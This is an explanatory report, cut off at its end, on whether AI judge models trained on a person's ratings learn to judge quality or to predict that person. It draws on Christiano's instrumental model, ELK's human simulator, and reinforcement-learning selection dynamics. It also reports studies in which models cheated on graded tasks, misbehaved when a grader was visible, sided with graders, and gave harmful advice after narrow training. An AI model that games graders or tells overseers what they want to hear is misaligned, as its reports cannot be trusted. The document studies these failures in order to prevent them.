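# Do AI Evaluations Show Independent Judgement or Predict an Evaluator's Preferences?

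## What is the difference between judging quality and predicting a judge?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, which lets it write answers, summaries and arguments. Developers and researchers now also use these models as judge models, which grade school essays, research proposals, philosophical arguments and the answers of other models. They usually test a judge model by comparing its ratings with a person's, and often the developer has already trained it on that person's ratings. If the ratings match, the model may be able to tell good work from bad, or it may only be able to predict that person's ratings.

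Suppose a magazine editor rates 1,000 essays from 1 to 10, and a developer trains a model on the essays and her ratings. The model then rates new submissions. When the editor rates some of the same submissions, her ratings mostly agree with the model's.

On one hypothesis, the model has learned to judge essays. It learned from the editor's marks what to look for, such as whether the evidence supports the claim, and it looks for the same things in new essays. On the other hypothesis, the model has learned to predict the editor, so it estimates the mark she would give, even when she would be wrong, and reports that estimate.

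The editor is competent, so judging an essay and predicting her score give the same answer for most essays. They give different answers for an essay like the following one. It argues that new streetlights cut burglary in a town, because burglaries fell from 120 to 90 in the year after the council installed them. The prose is lovely. But a table near the end shows that burglaries in the next town, which installed no lights, fell from 200 to 150. That is the same 25% drop, so the essay's own evidence undercuts its thesis. The editor has a soft spot for good prose and tends to skip tables, so she would give the essay a 9. A careful reader would give it perhaps a 4. A model that judges essays should output something near 4, while a model that predicts the editor should output 9. The streetlight essay is a conflict item, meaning a piece of work that people know the evaluator (here, the editor)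 misjudged, so that judging and predicting give different answers.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the same pair of hypotheses for question answering in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. Christiano imagines training an AI on questions that humans can reliably answer, in the hope that it will learn to answer honestly to the best of its ability. But the AI could also do well on those questions by predicting how a human would answer. On questions that no human could have answered alone, a model that predicts humans gives the human's wrong answer even when it has the information to give a better one.

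The distinction between judging quality and predicting the editor makes sense only if she can be wrong. If the magazine simply wants essays that she likes, predicting her is the whole job. Matt Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, argues that the art people like is not necessarily good, and that predicting what people will call beautiful is not the same as finding out what is beautiful. Prewitt also concludes that no finite test could measure how good a machine is at such judgements. That seems too strong for the streetlight essay, where anyone who reads the table can check the flaw, though it has more force for a poem. Ordinary raters certainly can respond to something other than what they are rating. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' evaluations of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance.

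### How a developer builds a judge model

The simplest judge model needs no special training. The developer writes a prompt (the text the model receives as input), pastes in the work and asks for a rating. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), the prompt usually includes a rubric (written instructions for what each score means), and the model returns a number or a yes or no. One of the rubrics in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, by Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), rates the logic of short stories. It gives a 1 to a story "full of absurd things" and a 5 to one that fully accords with common sense.

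The editor's model had a prompt, but its developer had also fine-tuned it, which means continuing to train an existing language model on a small, specialised set of examples so that its internal numbers shift toward producing the desired outputs. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a close real counterpart. That model's training data come from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which contains short position texts, critiques of them, and experts' ratings of the critiques. The topics are conceptual questions, such as whether utilitarianism is right, where arguments can make progress even though nobody has access to the correct answer or an agreed method for finding it. For each critique, the model assigns probabilities to the digits 0 to 9, and the training shifts those probabilities toward the expert's rating. The rating is the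 only feedback the model gets, and the training never includes an explanation of why the expert thought a critique weak.

Other judge models learn from preference data, which record which of two answers a person liked better. A reward model learns from these records to score answers, and developers use it to train other models by rewarding them for high-scoring answers. Which of the two hypotheses is true therefore affects what those other models learn. If the editor's model had only learned to predict her and was used as a reward model for an essay-writing AI, the AI would learn to write essays with lovely prose and bad tables.

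*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes how researchers mostly validate judge models by measuring how well they agree with people. Some report correlations with human ratings, and others count how often the model picks the same winner from a pair as people do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also reports the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' on a newer version of the Cooper dataset. All these figures measure agreement, so if the editor's marks are the right answers, a model that gives the streetlight essay a 9 scores better than one that gives it a 4.

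A model can also depart from the evaluator without exercising judgement. Cooper and colleagues include a mock proof that one can derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. The hidden "ought" is in the second premise. The model Claude Opus 4 gave the critique 0.9, a score that neither predicted the experts' ratings nor reflected the critique's flaw. Murugadoss and colleagues raise the possibility that judge models favour text resembling their training data, whatever the rubric says. So the two hypotheses about the editor's model are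 the interesting ones, but it might have learned something else.

### Three senses of "independent"

Somebody who asks whether the model's verdict is independent of the editor may have any of three things in mind.

The model's verdict is causally independent of the editor if the model did not learn it from her. The editor's model fails this test because it was trained on her marks. But nearly every human critic also learned to judge from somebody. Suppose the editor has an assistant who learned the trade from her over five years. Nobody would dismiss the assistant's opinion of the streetlight essay for that reason, especially if the assistant is the one who reads the tables.

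Two judgements can also be statistically dependent when neither influenced the other. In *Belief Dependence*, Zach Barnett imagines millions of people who use the same method to tell a chicken's sex from its strut. The method is right 90% of the time and nobody misapplies it. Even if each person discovered it alone, when they all declare a chicken male, the chance that it is male is 90%, the same as if only one of them had spoken. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann make the general point in *Independent Opinions?* (2013) that opinions can be statistically dependent even when people form them in complete isolation. A language model that has never seen the editor's marks could likewise share the editor's weakness for fine prose, picked up from the same sort of reading.

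Counterfactual independence is the degree to which a model's ratings would stay the same if the editor's tastes changed but the essays didn't. Say she comes to dislike quotations, and the developer retrains the model on her new marks or just tells it about the change. If the model then rates essays with quotations lower, those ratings were following her taste and can be no better than her taste. Independence is a matter of degree because training on bad enough marks would distort even a good model's ratings. It also isn't enough to make a model trustworthy, since a model that rated essays by word count would be unaffected by the editor's tastes but useless for judging quality.

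The word-count model lacks evidential independence. A verdict is evidentially independent if someone who already knows the editor's mark can learn more about the essay from it. Throughout this report, "independent judgement" means a verdict that responds to the work's quality and adds evidence beyond the evaluator's own verdict, and "evaluator prediction" means a verdict that the model reaches by estimating what the evaluator would say. Counterfactual and evidential independence bear on whether to trust the model because they concern what its verdict depends on now, whereas causal independence concerns only how the model was trained.

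### What a follower's agreement is worth

*Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), explains when a second opinion adds evidence. Goldman argues that a layperson choosing between rival experts should not simply count how many other experts take each side. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since their beliefs are the same, but a layperson who has already heard the guru gains no further evidence from hearing a thousand followers agree.

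The argument is a short piece of probability. Let $H$ be the claim that an essay is good, $X$ the event that the editor calls it good, and $Y$ the event that the model calls it good. On hearing both, one should multiply the odds on $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}.$$

The left-hand fraction is the weight of the editor's opinion, and the right-hand fraction is what the model adds. If the model always agrees when the editor calls something good, the right-hand fraction is 1 divided by 1, so the model adds nothing.

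Suppose an essay is equally likely to be good or bad, and the editor is right 80% of the time about both kinds. If she says "good", the odds that the essay is good are multiplied by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which raises the chance from 50% to 80%. If a second judge, equally reliable and with unrelated errors, agrees, the odds are multiplied by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second judge only copies the editor, the chance stays at 80%.

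Goldman adds that the copying need not be perfect. A follower who agrees with the leader only 80% or 40% of the time still contributes nothing if agreement is just as likely when the leader is wrong as when the leader is right. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". In Barnett's example, a student in a logic exam rolls a die, copies a classmate's answer unless it lands on six, and writes the opposite if it does. The table shows a model that behaves like this student, alongside one that learned from the editor but corrects half of her mistakes and never changes a verdict she got right.

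| The second judge | Agrees with the editor | Is right | Chance the essay is good if both call it good | Chance it is good if only the editor does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the editor | 100% | 80% | 80% | never happens |
| Copies her unless a die shows six | 83% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Learned from her, corrects half her mistakes | 90% | 90% | 89% | 0% |
| Works separately, right 80% of the time | 68% | 80% | 94% | 50% |

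An agreement score would rank the pure copy highest and the separate judge lowest, below even the die-roller, whose verdicts are useless to anyone who already has the editor's. An imperfect match with the editor is therefore no evidence of independence, because a poor predictor of the editor would also match imperfectly.

The model that corrects half her mistakes is preferable, and Goldman's account allows for it. An opinion can add evidence if it was formed independently of the other person's, as with a separate eyewitness. An opinion that relies on the other person's can also add evidence, if the second thinker considers objections that the first never considered and would have dissented had those objections succeeded. A layperson needs some reason to believe that the second judge would have noticed an error that the first missed.

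David Coady disputes the argument about followers in *When experts disagree* (2006), holding that its central principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey, whose objection Barnett discusses, points out that a follower may have chosen the leader carefully. If a student copies a classmate only after checking that she is good at logic, his copied answer seems to add some evidence that hers is right. Barnett replies that this evidence comes from the checking, since learning that the student trusted her would have been equally good evidence if he had missed the exam.

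Barnett's reply looks right. Even if it isn't, Lackey's point gives little help to the editor's model, because the developer, rather than the model, chose the editor. Any good reasons the developer had for choosing her are reasons to trust her marks, and anyone who knows those reasons has already taken them into account.

### Predicting a field, and predicting second thoughts

A model might predict what most critics in the field would say about an essay, rather than the editor's own first reaction. If three critics are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 90% of the time, so a model that forecast the majority perfectly would beat the editor without judging the essay itself. Whether its verdict counts as independent evidence depends on what one already knows. The verdict would be new evidence to an editor who knows only her own mark, but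 it would add nothing for someone who had already polled the three critics, as Barnett argues about a student who adopts whichever answer is most popular among her friends. A model that predicts the field's opinion also repeats the field's shared mistakes. If critics generally skip tables, it too gives the streetlight essay a 9.

The model might instead predict what the editor would say after reflection. If she saw the table, she would presumably lower her 9 to a 4. To predict that, the model itself has to find the problem with the table, so predicting her rating takes most of the same work as judging the essay. Something similar happened in Cooper and colleagues' project. When two experts disagreed sharply, they discussed it, and an expert who had overlooked something could add a new rating while the old one stayed on file. The later ratings are a better training target than first impressions.

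Emery Cooper, who rated nearly every critique, also reviewed her biggest disagreements with the strongest judge models. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it carries a risk that Prewitt describes on a larger scale. As people defer to a model that predicts their answers, those answers move toward the model's, and its measured performance rises even though the model has not improved.

Predicting what the editor would think after perfect reflection might still differ from judging quality. She may have convictions that no amount of thought would change, such as that a serious essay never uses the first person, and the prediction would include them. Christiano describes a further limit in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, which asks whether people would be happy with an AI that gave the answers of an idealised human. The AI must first translate what it knows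 into human concepts, and the translation discards information that may have been critical. If a flaw in an essay were visible only to someone with concepts the editor lacks, a model of her considered opinion would miss it too.

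## Why might training on a person's ratings teach a model to predict that person?

Training adjusts a model until its outputs come close to the marks in the training data, whatever method the model uses to produce them. The editor's model could therefore learn either to judge essays or to predict her. Which one it learns depends on which method fits her marks better and, if both fit equally well, on which one training is more likely to find. Christiano argued in 2021 that predicting people could have both advantages.

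### Christiano's argument

In Christiano's example, a model watches video of the past few days and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People make the training data by watching what happened next and writing down the answers. To do well, the model needs a world model, an internal picture of how events unfold and how people behave. It also needs a way to produce an answer in English from the world model, and Christiano describes two.

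The intended model translates what its world model contains into English. If the world model predicts that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow, the intended model reports the blackmail when asked. The instrumental model uses the same world model to predict what the people who label the data would write. If the blackmailer would also deceive those people, the instrumental model leaves the blackmail out. It is called instrumental because its good answers are only a means of matching the data. In the magazine example, the intended model judges essays, while the instrumental model predicts the editor, even when it has read the tables she skips.

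Christiano's first reason to expect the instrumental model is that it may be simpler. One can measure simplicity in bits, the number of yes-or-no choices it takes to write a model down. A simplicity prior is the assumption that each extra bit halves the chance of training arriving at that model. Suppose the world model takes $N$ bits, where $N$ is about a trillion. Christiano calls the part that turns the world model into answers a head. The instrumental head only has to use the world model to look up what people would write in the training data, so he gives it 1,000 bits. The intended head has to specify how English words correspond to the contents of the world model, so he gives it 10,000. With these invented numbers, the instrumental model takes $N + 1{,}000$ bits and the intended model takes $N + 10{,}000$, so a simplicity prior favours the instrumental model by a factor of $2^{9{,}000}$.

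The other reason is that people make mistakes. On a conflict item, the intended model is penalized for giving the right answer, while the instrumental model matches the person's mistake. Christiano points out that even a small advantage of this kind dominates if the dataset is large enough.

As a rough example, suppose the editor misjudges 50 of her 1,000 essays the way she misjudged the streetlight essay. Suppose also that a model that judges gives her actual mark on each of those 50 one eighth of the probability that a model of her gives it. Each misjudged essay then favours the model of her by 3 bits, because 8 is $2^3$. If judging had started with a 100-bit advantage in simplicity, predicting her would overtake it at the 34th misjudged essay.

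Only her bias, meaning the errors she would repeat on similar essays, has this effect. Her marks also contain noise, which is random variation from one occasion to the next. If she gave an essay a 9 because she had just had good news, neither model could have predicted that, so the essay favours neither.

Language models seem to have much of what an instrumental model needs. They first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and this is easier for a model that can tell who is writing. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes giving the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, 143 words by the journalist Timothy B. Lee. The model identified Lee, although the piece was newer than the model. Lee had published a lot that the model could have read, while the editor may have published nothing, but her 1,000 marks give the model a good deal of information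 about her.

### A remedy, and its problems

Christiano proposed a remedy in three steps. The first aims to offset the extra 9,000 bits that the intended model needs. The developer gives one world model both heads and imagines choosing the combined model in two stages. The first stage takes $N/2 + 11{,}000$ bits to choose the two heads and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. The second stage fills in the rest and accepts only versions in which the two heads agree on the training questions.

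Agreement is unlikely to happen by chance because it requires the simulated people to use English correctly. If only one in $2^{10{,}000}$ possible versions of people would do so, this requirement provides 10,000 bits of information about them, so the second stage needs $N/2 - 10{,}000$ bits.

| Model | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| Instrumental head alone | $N + 1{,}000$ |
| Intended head alone | $N + 10{,}000$ |
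| Both heads, free to disagree | $N + 11{,}000$ |
| Both heads, required to agree | $N + 1{,}000$ |

The two-headed model is no longer at a disadvantage to the instrumental one, because it learns the language and works out much of what it knows about people from that, while an instrumental model learns about people and works out the language from them. The second step tries to give the intended head an advantage. Alongside the simple labels, the developer collects some from a more careful process, with more cameras, more people and help from AI systems. This process catches some of the errors in the simple labels, and the developer adds the corrected answers to the training data. A head that predicts the simple labels now gets those items wrong.

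A head could still predict the careful process. Christiano hopes this would be harder, because the process includes AI systems as large as the model itself, and a model can't easily simulate something its own size. If predicting the careful process takes 2,000 bits, the two-headed model that fits the data with the fewest bits takes its answers from the intended head. Christiano called the assumptions behind this somewhat heroic. For the magazine, the second step would mean hiring a reader who checks tables and corrects some of the editor's marks. The model could then no longer succeed by predicting the editor, but it might well succeed by predicting the reader, who is only one more person and no harder to simulate than the editor.

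The third step deals with the errors that remain. The developer shows people two of the model's answers and trains on the comparison only when they are confident that one is worse, instead of training the model to match labels. Errors that the model can't detect do little harm. For example, if a chair is hidden from both the labellers and the model, a wrong count of the chairs doesn't teach the model to copy people. For essays, the drawback is that this step discards the close calls, where one would most want a better judge than the editor.

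Christiano soon found a further problem, which arises even if the model has no other need to predict people. The model can predict what the camera will show and then work out what a person would conclude from the footage, instead of translating the AI's concepts into human ones. This shortcut may be simpler, but it gives wrong answers whenever the footage misleads. Christiano didn't think the remedy, as it stood, would prevent this.

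Evan Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, tested the remedy as a contest between a defender, who proposes a way to make the intended model the simplest, and an attacker, who looks for an unintended model that is simpler still. Hubinger first asked whether there was a problem to solve, since a world model that includes people already includes their language, and the intended head might reuse it. Hubinger found this very plausible, but saw two ways it could fail. The world model might represent people as collections of neurons, which would make their language hard to extract. Or it might represent how people put things into words, including their mistakes, and a head that reused this representation would copy the mistakes.

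The attacks mostly exploit the reduced penalty for agreement. In the first step, a model can include a condition that the rest of the model must satisfy, and it is penalized only for stating that condition. An instrumental model can do the same with a different condition, such as requiring that one half of each training example be predictable from the other half. That could supply most of the world model, including the language, for very little penalty, and the intended head would then get no reduction for agreement.

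One can block this attack by requiring the heads to agree on every possible question, not just those in the training data. But the heads shouldn't agree on questions that people would get wrong, so the requirement has to exempt questions that people don't understand. Hubinger noticed that the easiest way to meet this requirement is then to fill in people who understand nothing, which exempts every question. He called this the "rocks for brains" problem and thought it basically fatal to that version. In a milder attack, the model fills in people who never do anything complicated to predict, such as choosing to live for a million years.

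Hubinger suggested repairs for several of these problems. The attacks show that one way of ruling out instrumental models doesn't work, but not that ordinary training produces such models. The bit-counting also simplifies how training works. Real training starts from one set of internal numbers and adjusts them a little at a time, so what the model can already do may matter more than how short its description is.

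### The human simulator and the direct translator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) put the same problem in a form that many other researchers took up. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will record, and a planner uses those predictions to choose actions. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that everything looked fine when it wasn't. The model's internal state may contain information about the tampering, and the question is how to train a second component, the reporter, to reveal it.

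In their standard example, the cameras guard a diamond. One possible reporter, a direct translator, answers according to what the predicting model's internal state implies about the diamond. Another, a human simulator, answers as a person would after watching the predicted video. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing the old scene in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

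Now suppose the training data $D$ contain only scenes that people understand perfectly. Both reporters give the same answers, and Bayes' rule compares them as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{translator} \mid D)}{P(\text{simulator} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{translator})}{P(D \mid \text{simulator})} \times \frac{P(\text{translator})}{P(\text{simulator})}.$$

The first fraction on the right is 1, for the same reason that a follower who always agrees with Goldman's guru adds no evidence for the guru's view. It stays at 1 however many such scenes are added, so the odds between the two reporters are the same after training sees the data as before. If the data include scenes that fooled the labellers, the fraction drops below 1 and favours the simulator. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that even if the answers contain no mistakes, the AI still has no reason to prefer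 the truth to what the questioner thinks is true.

Deleting the essays the magazine's editor misjudged would stop training from rewarding the model for copying her errors, but it wouldn't reward the model for judging. Only training on those essays with corrected marks would do that, and someone has to find the errors first.

The Alignment Research Center, where the three worked on the problem, offered prizes for training methods that would favour the direct translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One popular idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the human simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a faked one. But a simulator could also vary its answers by picking at random among the situations consistent with the video. Another idea was to penalise sudden flips in a reporter's answers. If a thief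 put up the screen a little faster on each attempt, until it went up between two frames of the video, the translator's answers about the last two attempts would barely differ, while the simulator's would flip.

A similar test is possible with essays. If the table in the streetlight essay is moved back one page at a time, a model of the editor should raise its mark sharply when the table reaches the point where she would stop reading. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is that a small change inside a model can represent a large change in the world, just as inserting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. An honest reporter's answer would then flip too.

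The researchers count a method as broken if they can describe a plausible case where it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show that no proposal is guaranteed to work, but they don't measure how often real models fail. For one proposal, they expected the best solution in practice to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others. The editor's model could easily do both, checking arguments for itself and copying her taste in prose.

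### From facts to quality

Whether Alice takes the train and whether the diamond is still there are questions of fact, so a good enough world model already contains the answers. Whether an essay deserves a 4 is a different kind of question. A model can find the figures for the next town, but two careful readers might still take off different numbers of points from an essay that ignores them. On a conceptual question, the readers might not even agree that something is a flaw.

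A commenter on Hubinger's post raised this difficulty in reply to Christiano, who had suggested settling open-ended questions through a debate about which answer is better, with the honest model supplying facts. The commenter replied that a model could still predict human judgements of the debate instead of judging it honestly, just as it could predict human answers instead of answering honestly. The commenter also doubted that training on clear cases would help much with unclear ones, because physical law constrains the world so tightly that a model can learn a lot about facts from sparse data, and it isn't obvious that anything constrains preferences in the same way. Hubinger was more hopeful that a model could be trusted with open-ended questions if it had learned to answer narrow ones in the intended way, but thought it would be hard to be confident that a model had learned to do so.

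The commenter is right that the model can't look up an essay's true score, but it may not need to. The editor's marks reflect both her standards and her lapses. As long as the two can be separated, a model could learn from the 950 essays she judged soundly that claims need evidence, and then apply this to tables she never reads.

Whether it is simpler to copy the rater or to apply her standards depends on how she departs from those standards. A model that copies her habit of skipping tables has less to do than one that reads them, but a model that copies her dislike of quotations has to learn that dislike as well as her standards. Training is therefore likely to pick up what she overlooks more readily than what she irrationally dislikes, at least while there are few ratings to learn from.

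### The case for optimism

Christiano's bit-count includes 10,000 bits for the intended model to learn to put its world model into English. A language model has already learned English before it is trained on the editor's marks. It has also read many reviews and refutations, so it may already represent something like the quality of an argument. If so, her marks only have to indicate that this quality is what she wants rated, and a few might be enough. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, relies on the same hope. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* reports that ten verified answers were enough to recover most of an ability that researchers had trained a model to hide.

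There is some evidence that training on a narrow set of examples can lead a model to draw on a broad concept. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it also began giving dangerous advice and praising Hitler. Training another model to use 19th-century bird names made it express 19th-century views about women. Training on good behaviour can also have broad effects. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training* reports that a model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks after OpenAI researchers mixed a small share of examples of traits such as truthfulness into its training. These experiments concern a model's character, so they are only indirect evidence about judge models, but they suggest that a few hundred marks might well lead a judge model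 to draw on a concept of good argument.

The editor's marks might also lead the model to use a concept of this particular editor, and the marks alone may not determine which concept it uses. An experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues, described in The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, showed how this can happen. They trained one copy of a model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by pro-American values, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by affordability. They then trained both copies on identical statements of those preferences. Afterwards the first copy took pro-American positions on policy, while the second favoured accessible products in art and fashion.

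This result illustrates the Bayesian point about the two reporters in an actual model. Both copies were trained on the same data, so their earlier training determined how each generalised. The result also suggests that a developer could try training the editor's model first on documents explaining that she gives higher marks for well-supported claims. Li and colleagues found that such documents have to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and that mentioning the two together wasn't enough. They didn't test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning.

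A model can also have good values and not use them when it is being graded. Astral Codex Ten describes a 2026 experiment by Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading. When a prompt told it that it would be graded and the grader was visible, it misbehaved on ethical questions too. The good results on ungraded tests are less reassuring for a judge model, because training grades every rating it gives. It could have an excellent concept of quality but not use it when asked for a score.

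### What reinforcement learning favours

Many judge models are general-purpose models that have been through a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicts which ways of thinking a model will end up with using two factors that resemble Christiano's two reasons. A way of thinking spreads more if it leads to behaviour that gets it selected, and some ways of thinking are more likely than others from the start.

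Biologists describe selection of this kind with the Price equation. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals the covariance between the trait and reward, divided by the average reward:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}.$$

Suppose half of a model's ratings come from judging the essay ($z = 0$) and half from predicting the editor ($z = 1$). The reward $w$ is 1 if the rating matches her mark and 0 otherwise. If she misjudges 5% of the essays and both methods work perfectly, the average reward is 1 for predicting and 0.95 for judging. The covariance is 0.0125 and the overall average reward is 0.975, so the share of predictions rises from 50% to about 51.3% in one round. If each method keeps growing in proportion to its reward, predictions make up 91% of the ratings after 45 rounds. If she misjudges no essays, the covariance is zero and the share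 stays at 50%.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on small language models and on an exactly solvable toy system. The toy system's reward depended only on a hidden quality that the trait tended to accompany. The trait still spread, closely following the equation, but a trait that was absent at the start never appeared. A judge model could develop a bias toward fine prose in the same way if its more accurate ratings happened to be the ones that also praised the writing. Geodesic, which studies what models bring into reinforcement learning, illustrates a similar rich-get-richer dynamic with its own toy model.

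For a fixed amount of computation, more varied training tasks may also favour strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Teun van der Weij and colleagues predict this in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), using Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework they introduce for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

If a model received 1,000 training updates, all on essays about town policy, the habit of looking for a comparison town would be reinforced throughout. If the updates were spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, that habit would get about ten of them, while the habit of working out what the grader wants could benefit from all 1,000. *Physics of RL* found a similar effect in an earlier toy model, where enough variety in the tasks made reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even when it started out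 very unlikely.

However, working out what is actually good also helps with nearly every task, so training on varied tasks should favour this strategy over narrow habits, just as it favours reward-seeking. Which of the two the model learns then depends on the graders' mistakes, as it depended on the editor's mistakes in the 45 rounds. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that a model sided more with its grader as reinforcement learning went on, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect.

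## Can a model that only predicts a person judge better than that person?

Yes, because people are inconsistent. A model trained on 1,000 of the magazine editor's marks has no data on which ones she gave after a bad night's sleep, so it learns roughly what mark she would give on average. That average is more accurate than a typical mark. So a model that judges better than the editor may only be reproducing her opinions more consistently than she does, with no independent judgement.

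### Quality, bias and noise

Some simple arithmetic shows how large this effect can be. Write each of the editor's ratings as

$$R = Q + B + N,$$

where $Q$ is the essay's true quality, $B$ is her bias, such as the extra marks she gives for lovely prose, and $N$ is noise. Assume that the three are uncorrelated, so that her bias helps bad essays as much as good ones. Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. Let $Q$ have a variance of 1, $B$ a variance of 0.25 and $N$ a variance of 0.5. These numbers are invented. The variances of uncorrelated quantities add up, so her ratings have a variance of 1.75.

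To get the correlation between two such quantities, one takes the variance of whatever they have in common and divides it by the square root of the product of their own variances. The editor's ratings and true quality have only $Q$ in common, so

$$\operatorname{corr}(R, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.75 \times 1}} \approx 0.76.$$

A perfect predictor of her average verdict outputs $Q + B$, because the noise averages out to zero. Its correlation with true quality is

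$$\operatorname{corr}(Q + B,\ Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.25 \times 1}} \approx 0.89.$$

A perfect judge outputs $Q$ and gets a correlation of 1, so the predictor's correlation is about halfway between the editor's and a perfect judge's, even though its only standards are hers. The predictor also gives the streetlight essay a 9 every time, because her mistake about it is part of $B$, whereas the editor herself might occasionally look at the table and catch the mistake.

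Now suppose the developer doesn't know the true quality of the essays, and tests both models against new ratings from the editor. These contain the same $Q$ and $B$ but fresh noise, $N'$:

$$\operatorname{corr}(Q + B,\ Q + B + N') = \frac{1.25}{\sqrt{1.25 \times 1.75}} \approx 0.85,$$

$$\operatorname{corr}(Q,\ Q + B + N') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 \times 1.75}} \approx 0.76.$$

The imitator gets a higher agreement score than the perfect judge. The highest possible score in this example is 0.85, because no model can predict the noise in her judgements, and only a model that has learned her bias can reach it. A developer who saw the perfect judge stay at 0.76 would probably conclude that it needed more training.

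The predictor helps someone who has seen only one of the editor's marks judge whether a low mark is due to a bad essay or to her having a bad night. But they could get the same help by asking her to mark the essay again on other days. The average of ten of her marks would correlate at 0.88 with true quality. The predictor adds nothing to her settled opinion, so its verdicts are still evaluator prediction. To show that a model does more than predict her, a developer would have to show that it beats her average verdict (0.89 here), not just her individual marks (0.76).

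### Testing against a second rater

A cross-rater test can expose an imitator by scoring a judge model trained on one person's ratings against another person's ratings. Suppose a second rater has as much bias and noise as the editor, but the bias is unrelated to hers. The model of the editor then has only $Q$ in common with the second rater's ratings, so its correlation with them is $1/\sqrt{1.25 \times 1.75}$, or 0.68. The perfect judge still gets 0.76, so it now scores higher than the model of the editor.

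The table includes a further model, which is exactly as accurate as the predictor but makes errors unrelated to anybody else's.

| | True quality | The editor's next ratings | A second rater with a separate bias | A second rater with the same bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the editor's ratings | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Perfect predictor of the editor | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Equally accurate judge with its own errors | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
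| Perfect judge | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Against the second rater with a separate bias, the predictor and the equally accurate judge both get 0.68. The cross-rater score alone therefore shows how accurate a model is but not how it reached its verdicts. The change in score between raters is more informative, because the predictor falls from 0.85 with the editor to 0.68 with the second rater, while the judge with its own errors gets 0.68 with both. If the second rater is noisier than the editor, every model's score will fall, so the developer should also check how far the score falls for a model that never saw the editor's marks.

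The last column shows how the test can fail. If the second rater also loves fine prose and skips tables, a model of the editor predicts the second rater as well as it predicts the editor, and it beats the perfect judge again. This can happen even if the raters share only part of the bias. If the shared part has variance $v$, the predictor's correlation with the second rater is $(1 + v)/\sqrt{1.25 \times 1.75}$, which exceeds the perfect judge's 0.76 once $v$ is above about 0.12, slightly less than half the variance of the editor's bias.

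Adding more raters with the same bias wouldn't help, because ratings alone don't distinguish a shared bias from quality. If all the raters reward fine prose, their ratings will look the same whether or not fine prose makes the essays better.

In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu attribute agreement between experts to shared information and similar training. In their mathematical model, each expert takes a weighted average of the available cues, with some random error. If the cues are correlated, even experts who weight them quite differently will agree. Well-argued essays are often well written too, so an editor who marks prose and an editor who marks arguments would agree about most submissions. The streetlight essay would be one of the few they disagreed about.

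Broomell and Budescu also give an earlier formula for how many independent experts a correlated group is worth. If there are $J$ experts and the correlation between any two is $\rho$, the number is

$$\frac{J}{1 + (J - 1)\rho}.$$

Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. By the formula, the 13 were equivalent to about 1.6 independent experts. Some of their agreement may have come from being accurate, and the correlation alone can't show how much.

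In a cross-rater test of the editor's model, a statistician who finds most prose tiresome would therefore be a better second rater than another magazine editor.

### Models of clinicians

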